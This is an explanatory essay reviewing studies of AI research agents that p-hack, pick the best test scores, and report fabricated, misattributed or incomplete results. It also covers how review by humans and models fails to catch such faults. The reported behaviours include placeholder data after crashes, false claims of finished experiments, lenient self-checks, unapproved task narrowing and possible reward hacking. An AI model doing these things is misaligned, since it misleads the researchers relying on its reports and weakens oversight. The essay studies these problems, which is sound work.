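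Selective analysis differs from fabrication because every number in the report is real. Anyone with the data and the code can repeat the calculation and get 0.03. Running eight analyses is not wrong either. An agent that reported all eight would be exploring the data honestly, and readers could see that it found nothing in the other seven. The 0.03 misleads readers only because they assume the agent ran one test.

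Researchers can analyze data selectively without meaning to. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a "garden of forking paths", in which a researcher runs a single analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had looked different. For example, a researcher might notice a few extremely long hospital stays among the oldest patients and drop that group. That choice is reasonable, but the researcher might have kept the group if those stays had been short, so the p-value is still misleading.

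### Four ordinary choices

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated psychology experiments in which the treatment had no effect, to measure how much a few such choices raise the false-positive rate. The simulated researcher could choose between two related outcome measures or average them, add ten participants per group if the first 20 gave no significant result, choose whether to account for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions.

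Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between about 8% and 13%. All four together raised it to about 61%, because the researcher could combine every option with every other. That is close to the 64% for 20 independent analyses in the earlier table. The imaginary researcher always reported a significant result if any combination produced one, so the 61% is the rate these choices permit, not an estimate of how often real psychologists report false positives.

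### Choosing the experiment with the best test score

In machine learning, the preferred result is usually a high score on a test set, which is held-out data meant for one final evaluation. If a system scores several methods on the test set and reports only the best, the test set no longer protects against an inflated score.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two open-source systems, The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, search many analyses and report only one. Agent Laboratory takes a research idea, runs experiments on it and writes a paper. The researchers invented a puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data. The task was to classify strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

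They collected 20 research projects and took five finished experiments from each, ranked so that the best experiment had the best training, validation and test scores and the worst had the worst of all three. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiment from both versions.

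| Share of 200 choices | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 chose the best-trained experiment | 82% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst-trained experiment | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the best-trained experiment | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst-trained experiment | 1% | 10% |

Both systems relied on the test scores, and The AI Scientist-v2 did so much more heavily. This is a reasonable way to guess which method works best, since a high test score is evidence that a method generalises. But when a system chooses a method for its test score, that score tends to be too high, and a reader of the paper can't tell by how much. The reversed sets are also unnatural, because a method that trains badly and tests well would make a careful researcher look for a bug. The experiment therefore shows what the systems base their choices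 on, but not how much they overstate results in their ordinary papers.

Later accounts sometimes describe this finding too broadly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), for example, cites Luo and colleagues, among others, for the claim that AI scientist systems p-hack "frequently and without human direction". Luo and colleagues also tested for two other kinds of misconduct and did not find them.

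The researchers tested for peeking at the test data during training by corrupting 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that didn't peek could score only about 80% or 70%. A few runs of The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores of up to 100%, but this was because the system had used only part of the data or had generated its own, not because it had peeked. The papers did not always disclose this, which is a serious fault.

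Luo and colleagues also tested for deliberate misuse of metrics. They defined two equally valid measures of accuracy and added errors that lowered one more than the other. A system choosing the more flattering measure would have picked the one that the errors lowered less. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist-v2 often reported both, and sometimes replaced them with measures of its own.

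The two systems also chose badly when picking four of 20 datasets to work on. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections. When The AI Scientist-v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not. An easy dataset makes a method's score look impressive, although a high previous score is also harder to beat. The systems made these choices before running any experiments, so they were not selecting among their own results.

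*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that agents in an evaluation called InnovationEval did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. When the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the task's scope, little of the claimed improvement remained.

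### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Many sciences have no test set, and the preferred result may be whatever the analyst already believes. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposite beliefs about four disputed questions and had them analyse the same data for each question. The questions were about the effects of immigration on attitudes to the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight.

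Each agent received a short paragraph stating its belief, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Nobody asked it for a particular result. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results as it worked. At the end it chose one of the 100 models as its finding. The team ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, which produced 160 reports.

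On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams whose members had stated their views on immigration before analysing the same survey. The teams estimated how much support for welfare changes with each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed in the same direction by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. Agents with opposite beliefs also reached different conclusions on the other three questions.

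The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, so noise alone could produce part of the agents' disagreement. The gap may have been larger in the real data because different measures of immigration led to systematically different estimates there. Models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while models that used the number arriving were much more likely to give positive ones.

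A run of about 100 models took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model. After another agent checked and repaired the 160 resulting reports, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of them (86%). The gaps above come only from those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields rated 40 of the reports, and a majority of the reviewers passed 31.

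The human reviewers often disagreed, so a pass from any one of them is weak evidence of quality. But even perfect reviewers would have had trouble detecting the selection, because the review covered a summary of the one model the agent had reported, and the task was to judge whether it contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. The drug analysis with the p-value of 0.03 would pass such a review, because its only flaw is that the report omits the other seven analyses.

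### Exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues used the record of the agents' work to trace where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Their average estimates then moved apart from round to round, through the tenth, as they tried different kinds of models. The researchers attribute this growth in the gap to exploration. The gap widened again when each agent chose its final model, which they attribute to selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions.

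Suppose two groups of agents start with the same average estimate. By the tenth round their averages are 0.008 apart, and the estimates from the models they finally report are 0.020 apart. Exploration accounts for 0.008 of the final gap and selection for the other 0.012.

One cause of the drift was that agents examined unwelcome results more critically. Two agents with opposite beliefs found small negative associations between immigration and welfare support in similar basic models. The anti-immigration agent treated this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and planned to adjust for them. That is a good reason to try another model, and across the whole study such adjustments made positive estimates less likely. The process was still biased, because only the agent whose belief the result contradicted raised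 this concern.

Agents also favoured measures that suited their beliefs. Immigrant arrivals tended to give positive estimates, and the odds that a model used this measure were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones.

Exploration bias is harder to correct than selection bias. If an agent published all 100 of its models, readers could see that it had picked an unusual one, but not which models it never tried because it stopped once its results were satisfactory. Miao and colleagues therefore pooled models from agents with opposing and neutral views, and proposed judging a reported result by how extreme it is within that pool, a measure they call the m-value. On the immigration question, the pool held 4,392 models that had passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative, but there were significant results in both directions.

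### When a direct request changed little

By contrast, when Alizadeh and colleagues tested coding agents on the same immigration question, neither a stated anti-immigration belief nor a direct request for supportive results changed the agents' estimates much. The request was to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The share of estimates that were significantly negative, and so supported the hypothesis, rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex. Both changes were within the margin of error.

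The request mainly affected Claude Code's verdicts, which switched from mostly unsupportive to mostly supportive. Codex went only from 3 supportive verdicts in 20 runs to 5. In most cases Claude Code left out the criterion for what would count as support, rather than loosening one it had written down. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such criterion, compared with nine under the ordinary instructions. At least ten of those 12 runs ended in a supportive verdict, compared with two of the nine. An agent can therefore select among conclusions even when it hardly selects among models.

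Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, got results between these two. They ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets with four language models. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, but asking it to look for support had a large effect. When the researchers openly encouraged a p-hacking-style search, agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

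### Why the results differ

Miao and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues used overlapping survey data and similar kinds of agents, but they gave the agents very different jobs.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Each round built on earlier results | A written plan before any analysis |
| Outcomes | The agent could choose among six | The agent had to include all six |
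| Rules | Analyse the data rigorously | Do not tune results; report failed models |
| Estimates compared | The one model each agent chose | All the models in each run |
| Agents compared | Opposite beliefs | One belief or request against ordinary instructions |

The difference in planning probably matters most. An agent that has to fit ten more models after seeing the last ten has more opportunity and more reason to follow the results it likes than an agent that has already committed to a plan. The rule against tuning results may also have offset the request for supportive results.

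Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. If an agent fits 100 models and reports the most favourable, the average of all 100 hardly reflects that choice. But the average would still reflect biased exploration, so the agents in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues do seem to have explored more even-handedly. Comparing opposite beliefs also allows a larger gap, because estimates can move in both directions, whereas adding an anti-immigration belief could only push estimates further in the direction that most models of these data already showed.

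The language models differed too. Miao and colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Alizadeh and colleagues used the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Running the same agents under both sets of rules would show how much of the difference is due to the rules, but nobody has done this yet.

Better models may not solve the problem. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 language models on simulated hospital prices with a known effect built into the data. A merger raised prices in three of six departments, and a correct analysis that pooled all departments would find an average increase of about 1.8%. The researchers told each model that they wanted to determine the merger's effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that prices did not rise.

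The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording often changed their answers most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much smaller estimates when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable analyst knows more ways to analyse a dataset and is better at guessing what the user hopes to hear. Fourteen models are too few to establish a general law, and these models were answering single requests instead of running long projects. But because the true effect was known, this study, unlike the immigration studies, could show that the wording moved the models away from the truth.

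### Choosing the labels

An analyst can also be selective when preparing the data, before the statistical analysis. Researchers increasingly use language models to turn text into data. For example, to test whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, they can have a model label every passage and compare the two parties. They choose the model and write the prompt, and each combination produces slightly different labels. An agent can try several combinations, keep the labels that give a significant difference, and report only the standard test on those labels.

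In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt could change the result of a hypothesis test. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They treated the conclusion from human labels as correct. Where human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where human labels did show an effect, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction for 68.3%.

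These numbers are what a determined analyst could achieve by trying every combination. An honest analyst who picked one reasonable combination would still have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models, and about half the time with the smallest. Most of those errors were failures to detect real effects. They come from inaccurate labels, so no rule against selection would remove them. When Baumann and colleagues used just 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%.

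### Agents with no stated preference

The persona experiments gave agents a belief to defend, but most discovery agents won't have one. The evidence so far suggests that they can still choose which analysis to report based on its result, if they see the results as they search and treat a significant result as a success.

In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), 11 language models analysed simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Each model spent ten rounds looking for a good way to adjust the estimate, seeing the p-value each time, and then told a product team whether the effect was significant. The models weren't told which answer the team wanted. They reported a false positive in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, about twice the expected 5%.

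A false positive rate below the 40% that ten independent tests could have produced doesn't necessarily mean that the models held back from picking significant results. The researchers took ten rounds of adjustments from a version of the task that did not allow this kind of search, applied them all to the complete data and always reported the most significant result. This gave false positives in 8.8% to 12.1% of experiments. Different adjustments to one experiment tend to give similar answers, so even an analyst who deliberately picked the best p-value would have gained little. An analyst could gain much more by searching a survey with six outcomes and several measures of immigration.

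Agents don't always use their freedom to choose among analyses to get a favourable result. Under their ordinary instructions, the agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested had many models to choose from, but declared the hypothesis supported in only 5 of 40 runs. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) found stronger selection in an analysis of employment data. Agents chose a given way of measuring employment, or of adjusting for fixed differences, at least twice and up to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. Their behaviour varied by model and context, and they still chose their default measure 39% of the time when another gave a more significant result.

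A reward for positive results would give every agent a reason to search many analyses and report one, whatever its habits or opinions. Based on Miao and colleagues' figures, each further model costs about 1.7 cents. If each has a 1% chance of producing a significant result, an agent maximising its reward should keep searching whenever such a result is worth more than about $1.70. At the same odds, a human analyst who needed an hour per model, at $40 an hour, would stop unless the result was worth $4,000.

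The form of the reward also affects which result the agent reports. If every p-value below 0.05 earns the same reward, the agent gains nothing by continuing past that threshold. If small changes to one analysis lower the p-value from 0.09 to 0.07 and then to 0.048, the agent will stop and report 0.048. Many such searches would produce a cluster of p-values just under 0.05. *Inference after coding agents* found such a cluster, which arose mostly because the agents had searched through different specifications. If the reward instead grows as the p-value shrinks, the agent is likely to keep searching and report the most extreme result it can find.

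Neither reward inherently favours one side of the immigration debate. An agent rewarded for statistical significance could report that immigration reduces welfare support or that it increases it, since defensible models of the data support both conclusions. A reward for surprise, like the one in AutoDiscovery, would also push the agent toward one of them. If the language model used to measure surprise assigns a higher probability to a negative effect, positive estimates receive a larger reward, which gives the agent a reason to look for them, just as an instruction to believe in them would.

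## Fabricated and misreported results

Selective analysis at least starts from real numbers. An agent can also report results that no experiment produced, or attach a real number to the wrong experiment. For example, an agent might write that its new method scored 84.2% on average over three training runs. Its files could show any of the following:

| What the files show | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
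| No run of the new method | Fabrication |
| Three runs averaging 81.0%, with 84.2% as the old method's score | Misattribution |
| One run, which scored 84.2% | Unreported narrowing of the task |
| Three runs averaging 84.2%, inflated by a bug nobody noticed | Honest error |

We can separate these cases by checking whether the reported number or claim traces back to a recorded run of the described method. A fabricated result has no run behind it, and a misattributed result comes from a run of something else. In unreported narrowing, the run used the right method but did less work than the paper describes. An honest error passes this check because the report matches the run and the fault is in the experiment.

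The test classifies reports but can't determine motives, because the files would look the same whether an agent copied the old method's score by accident or on purpose. A missing record doesn't prove fabrication either, since the agent may have computed a number without saving it. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes a system for auditing research agents, makes similar distinctions. It reserves "fabrication" for work with no execution record and has separate categories for descriptions that a record contradicts and for claims that the records neither support nor contradict.

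### Into the Unknown

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed unpublished directions that built on their own work. The topics included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the experiments could run on computers. About half of the tasks had no single number to improve. One such task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm could tolerate before it gave a wrong answer.

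Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification listing every condition the grader would check. It had internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the system relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. The agent then submitted a paper, the code and the logs.

Separate rubrics, or lists of criteria, covered integrity and the scientist's direction. Together they assessed whether the paper described the work truthfully, whether the submission was complete, and whether it met the scientist's standard for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met if at least three of the four gradings agreed that it was. To pass on integrity, completeness or the scientist's standard, a paper had to meet every criterion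 for it.

None of the 135 papers passed all three checks, and 114 failed the integrity check. Of the 21 that passed it, one was also complete. No paper met the scientist's standard.

| Integrity failure | Papers, of 135 |
|---|---|
| Mismatch between paper and code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
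| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

Many papers failed in several ways. The plainest form of fabrication in the table is the hard-coded result, which the agent typed into a program instead of computing. Many other failures were less dramatic. *Beyond fabrication*, which re-analysed the judge's verdicts, describes, for example, a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another that reported ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

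Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed on integrity, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers by the other six agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) passed.

### What the agents did during the runs

Lee and colleagues also searched the records of 64 runs for three behaviours they had chosen in advance. An AI agent proposed instances, and three of the researchers checked them.

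The most common behaviour was lenient self-checking, which occurred in 58 of the 64 runs. An agent would run a narrow check and take it as proof of something much broader. In a study of quantum circuits, Claude Opus 4.8 had to run its method on four problems with two hardware layouts each. It checked only for the four results from one layout, then reported that all eight combinations had passed.

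In 34 runs, the agent failed to backtrack, meaning it recognised an unmet requirement but moved on instead of trying again. GPT-5.6 Sol developed a model of the forces between atoms that beat the baseline on one split of the data but lost to it when fitted to all the data. The model also did worse on three other metals. After many attempts to improve it, the agent wrote the paper around these results. It failed the task but reported the failure. A reward that punished this as harshly as a false claim would give agents a reason to hide their failures.

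In 21 runs, the agent cut the task down without permission. In one, GLM-5.3 was supposed to learn 64 filters from colour images. It noted that its machine could handle this, estimated that six runs would take 30 hours, and used 16 filters with fewer and smaller images, although it had no deadline. It disclosed the smaller numbers in its closing message.

These counts mostly describe the weaker agents. The researchers drew the 64 runs from 105 of the 135 papers. They write that the sample covers all nine agents, but their list of audited runs includes only seven, leaving out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All six runs without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only audited agent with any paper that passed on integrity.

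### The checker that copied an incomplete schedule

In one audited run, a false claim of completeness arose without any invented data. Claude Fable 5 was trying to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing its kernel, a mathematical function at the core of the method. It planned to test four families of kernels at two values of a setting, 6 and 7, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments listed these families only at 7.

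The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished. This program took its list of experiments from the launcher, not from the plan. It found an output for each one and reported 41 out of 41 complete, but the four experiments at the value 6 had never run. The agent trusted this result in later reviews and declared that no experiments were outstanding.

The check compared the finished experiments with the launched ones, when it should have compared them with the planned ones. It could therefore report that every experiment had finished even if the launcher had left out most of the plan.

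The audit found no point at which the agent decided to drop the four experiments. The claim of completeness in the agent's paper would have been false even if every number had been correct and traceable. The tracing test therefore has to run from the paper back to the runs, which can expose fabricated and misattributed numbers, and also forward from the plan, which is needed to find missing experiments.

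### How much the grading explains

All-or-nothing grading makes small differences look large. Each paper had about 18 integrity criteria. An agent that meets each criterion independently 98% of the time would meet all 18 in about 70% of its papers. At 90%, that falls to 15%. The real results were similar. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria and 73% of its papers passed, while Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% and 27% of its papers passed.

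Lee and colleagues also tried passing papers that met at least 90% of the criteria. This raised the number of papers that passed on integrity from 21 to 31, but the other six agents still had none. These agents met only 54% to 67% of the criteria, so strict grading doesn't explain their failure.

Strictness matters more for completeness. The judge found required files or records missing or inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. In at least one task, this was not entirely the agents' fault, because the specification required them to use reference data that was missing from their files and did not allow them to generate a replacement. Missing or inadequate files and records are therefore part of the reason no paper passed every check.

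GPT-6 Astra may have favored OpenAI's models as a judge, since it ranked itself first and another OpenAI model second. To test this, *Beyond fabrication* had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again on integrity. Claude passed 12 of them, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, but both put the groups of agents in the same order. Claude failed the OpenAI agents on 1.3% of criteria, Anthropic's on 8.1% and the open-weight agents on 23.9%. The OpenAI agents' papers also scored best when checked by a program that traces numbers without using a language model, though it covered only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers.

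The OpenAI agents' lead is therefore probably real. The figure of 114 failures is less reliable, because a different judge would probably have passed more papers.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

For *Beyond fabrication*, two of its researchers also labelled 256 individual numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. The researchers traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result. They found another 47 in the agent's files only with a different meaning, and could not find the remaining six.

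| Reported in the paper | Found in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| Fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | Fidelity of 0.99920 for the baseline |
| Error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | Standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different experiment |
| Circuit overhead of 1.57 times | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed rather than invented.

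The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the files contain so many numbers that a wrong value usually matches something. The researchers tested this by adding seven to the last digit of reported values, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 88% of these wrong values still matched an entry in the files. If agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, a similar share might have matched by chance, and the annotators would have labelled them as misattributed. The baseline's fidelity looks like a mix-up, but the match for 1.57 seconds could easily be a coincidence. The study doesn't show how many of the numbers were invented.

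Searching for a number in the files is a poor test, so the researchers' program also compares the words around each number. One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits, and the program found 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". It then tried ten slightly different values and certified the number because none of them matched a similar description as well. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The program did not certify this result because the best match was a configuration setting.

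The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of all the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable too. A designer could reward certified numbers but should not treat the rest as false. An agent could still exploit this reward by writing an invented number into a results file under a suitable name. To prevent this, something outside the agent's control has to write the records.

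### An earlier finding of invented data

Much of the concern about fabrication by research agents comes from an older experiment in *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten machine learning research tasks. In eight of them, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments.

Fabrication often happened after a program crashed or required software was missing. The agent filled the gap with plausible numbers and continued, even when instructed not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases from the paper alone. One noticed a reported score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. The model judge found more cases because it could also read the code and logs.

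The often-quoted 80% figure comes from one agent and ten tasks, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The model is also old. In *Into the Unknown*, hard-coded results appeared in only two of 135 papers. The two studies used different tasks and categories, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but outright invention of data seems to have become rarer. False claims about completed work clearly remain common.

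### Reward hacking or incapacity?

An agent might misreport its work because training has rewarded papers that look finished, or because it can't keep track of a long project. In their files, Lee and colleagues call the integrity rubric a "Reward Hacking Check Rubric", a name that assumes the first explanation. They are more cautious in their audit notes, where they write of one case that the record "does not establish deception or absence of effort".

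The placeholder data are the best evidence for reward hacking, because an agent whose program has just crashed has the information it needs to report a failure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to prioritize output that looked complete. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents misrepresent results under pressure to finish, cites analyses of other systems' logs that found the same pattern.

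Some checks in *Into the Unknown* also focused on appearance. Claude Opus 4.8 searched its paper for words such as "TODO" and "placeholder", counted layout errors and declared the paper verified. It later noticed that a table listed only 17 of the method's 27 features.

But other errors did not obviously benefit the agents. Claude Fable 5 had no deadline, and its four missing experiments contributed to its failure on completeness. Agents also corrected mistakes that had made their results look better. GLM-5.3 first claimed to have reproduced a known rate of particle creation, then found that its simulation was off by a factor of 39 and withdrew the claim.

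Matching numbers to experiments is also difficult for these models. In *Beyond fabrication*, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers as correct, even though it had each number's context, the best-matching entries from the files and written labelling rules. A model that misses 40% of these errors when told to look for them will probably make some by accident.

After accounting for the agent and the task, the study found no clear link between running time and integrity. Longer runs were less truthful overall, but only because the agents that ran longest were also among the weakest. This is evidence against one simple version of the incapacity explanation, in which agents merely lose track as their records grow.

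The two explanations can also both be true. Checking takes effort, and a reward based only on the finished paper is the same whether or not the agent checked. Training on such a reward could make careless agents more common without any of them learning to deceive, much as careless laboratories spread in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

The direction of the errors would help separate the explanations. Random mistakes should make the agent's method look worse about as often as better. They would favour the method in 32 or more of 47 cases only about 1% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for a split that uneven. *Beyond fabrication* labels where each number came from, but not whether the error favoured the method. An uneven split still wouldn't prove intent, because an agent may check disappointing numbers more carefully.

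A better experiment would give an agent the same task, in which one program always crashes, under two reward rules. An honest report of the crash would earn full credit under the first rule, while only a finished result would earn it under the second. If the agent invented data much less often under the first rule, the incentive would be an important cause. If errors were equally common under both, that would suggest the agent couldn't avoid them.

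Existing evidence doesn't replace this experiment. Ding and colleagues describe a test called EviBound, in which an agent guided only by prompts claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results passed verification. Claims matched verified results only when the system itself enforced the checks. But enforced checks can block a false claim whatever its cause, so their success doesn't show why the agent made false claims.

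The remedy depends on the cause. If agents mostly mix up their results, software could copy each number from the results file into the paper. *Beyond fabrication* predicts that this would remove most of the misattribution it found. If agents have instead learned that a finished paper gets a higher reward than an admitted failure, copying numbers automatically won't be enough, and the designer has to change what gets rewarded.

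## Reviewers as the source of reward, human and machine

When no benchmark can score a piece of research, designers usually have a reviewer judge it. Journals and funders have long relied on human reviewers, but developers of discovery agents often use a model instead because it can grade thousands of papers overnight.

A review score can measure a paper's soundness, interest and polish. A sound paper has evidence that supports its claim, an interesting one makes a claim that would matter if it were true, and a polished one looks clear, complete and professional. A well-written report of a 12-patient study in which a cheap drug halved recovery time after surgery is interesting and polished but not very sound. A reviewer might give it the same 6 out of 10 as a careful study that confirms what everyone expected.

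An agent optimised against the total score will raise whichever part is easiest to raise. Polish is the easiest, since a language model can rewrite a paper in minutes. Good writing by a human may be weak evidence of careful work, but it stops being evidence once every paper is well written. Interest is also easy to raise, because the agent can choose a bolder hypothesis or exaggerate the importance of an ordinary one. Bolder hypotheses are less often true, so the score can rise while the share of true findings falls. Making the drug study sounder might require recruiting another 200 patients, but the agent could make it look sounder with much less effort, for instance by not mentioning that three patients dropped out.

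Grading soundness separately would help if reviewers could ignore everything else about a paper, but they seem to find this hard. *Emerging trends in peer review* cites two experiments in which reviewers preferred papers with positive results to papers with negative or mixed ones, even though the methods were identical.

### How often human reviewers agree

In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who chaired the 2014 programme, analyse the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The 2021 organisers repeated it on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

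| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Opposite decisions | 26% | 23% |
| Opposite decisions expected from random choice | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Some of the disagreements were borderline, and counting those as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. In a simulation based on ICLR reviews, *The Review Lottery* (2026) finds about the same rate as the 2021 experiment.

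The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other set chose 25, but they agreed on only three. A reward for only the very best papers would therefore be more arbitrary than a reward for acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. The shared half doesn't necessarily measure quality. As they point out, two committees that both chose papers by the number of references would agree and still be wrong.

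They also checked the scores against citations seven years later. Among accepted papers they found no correlation, but among rejected papers those with higher scores received more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to see, and citations are themselves only a proxy for quality.

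An agent can exploit noisy reviews by resubmitting a rejected paper without improving it. If every rejected paper had a 15% chance of acceptance from each new committee, 56% would be accepted within five more attempts. The real figure would be lower, because some papers would be rejected every time, but resubmitting takes an agent almost no effort.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Medical researchers have tested whether reviewers notice mistakes by adding some to a paper. In a trial reported in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998), researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none of them spotted more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign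 their reports affected how many weaknesses they found.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers with nine major errors each to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, and short training courses hardly helped. They most often noticed biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

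Some errors are easier to see than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. Three reviewers who each catch 30% of the errors therefore tend to catch fewer between them than the roughly two thirds expected if their chances were independent. Other faults don't show in the manuscript, which is why an AI reviewer could pass 86% of the reports from agents with opposite beliefs about the same data.

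Optimisation makes the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that it concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Suppose half of an agent's errors are conspicuous and reviewers catch 60% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch 10%. If each round of training removes the errors that reviewers catch, subtle errors make up 92% of those left after three rounds. Reviewers would then catch about 14% of the agent's errors, down from 35%. The agent would make fewer errors overall, but a clean review would be much weaker evidence about those that remained.

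### The AI Scientist's accepted paper

The AI Scientist's best-known success was with human reviewers. Lu and colleagues submitted three manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop that covered the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had not worked. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The team withdrew it, as planned from the start, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

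The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would produce about two acceptances on average, and at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. The acceptance of one of the agent's three papers is therefore no sign that they were better than typical submissions, though three papers are too few to show that they were worse.

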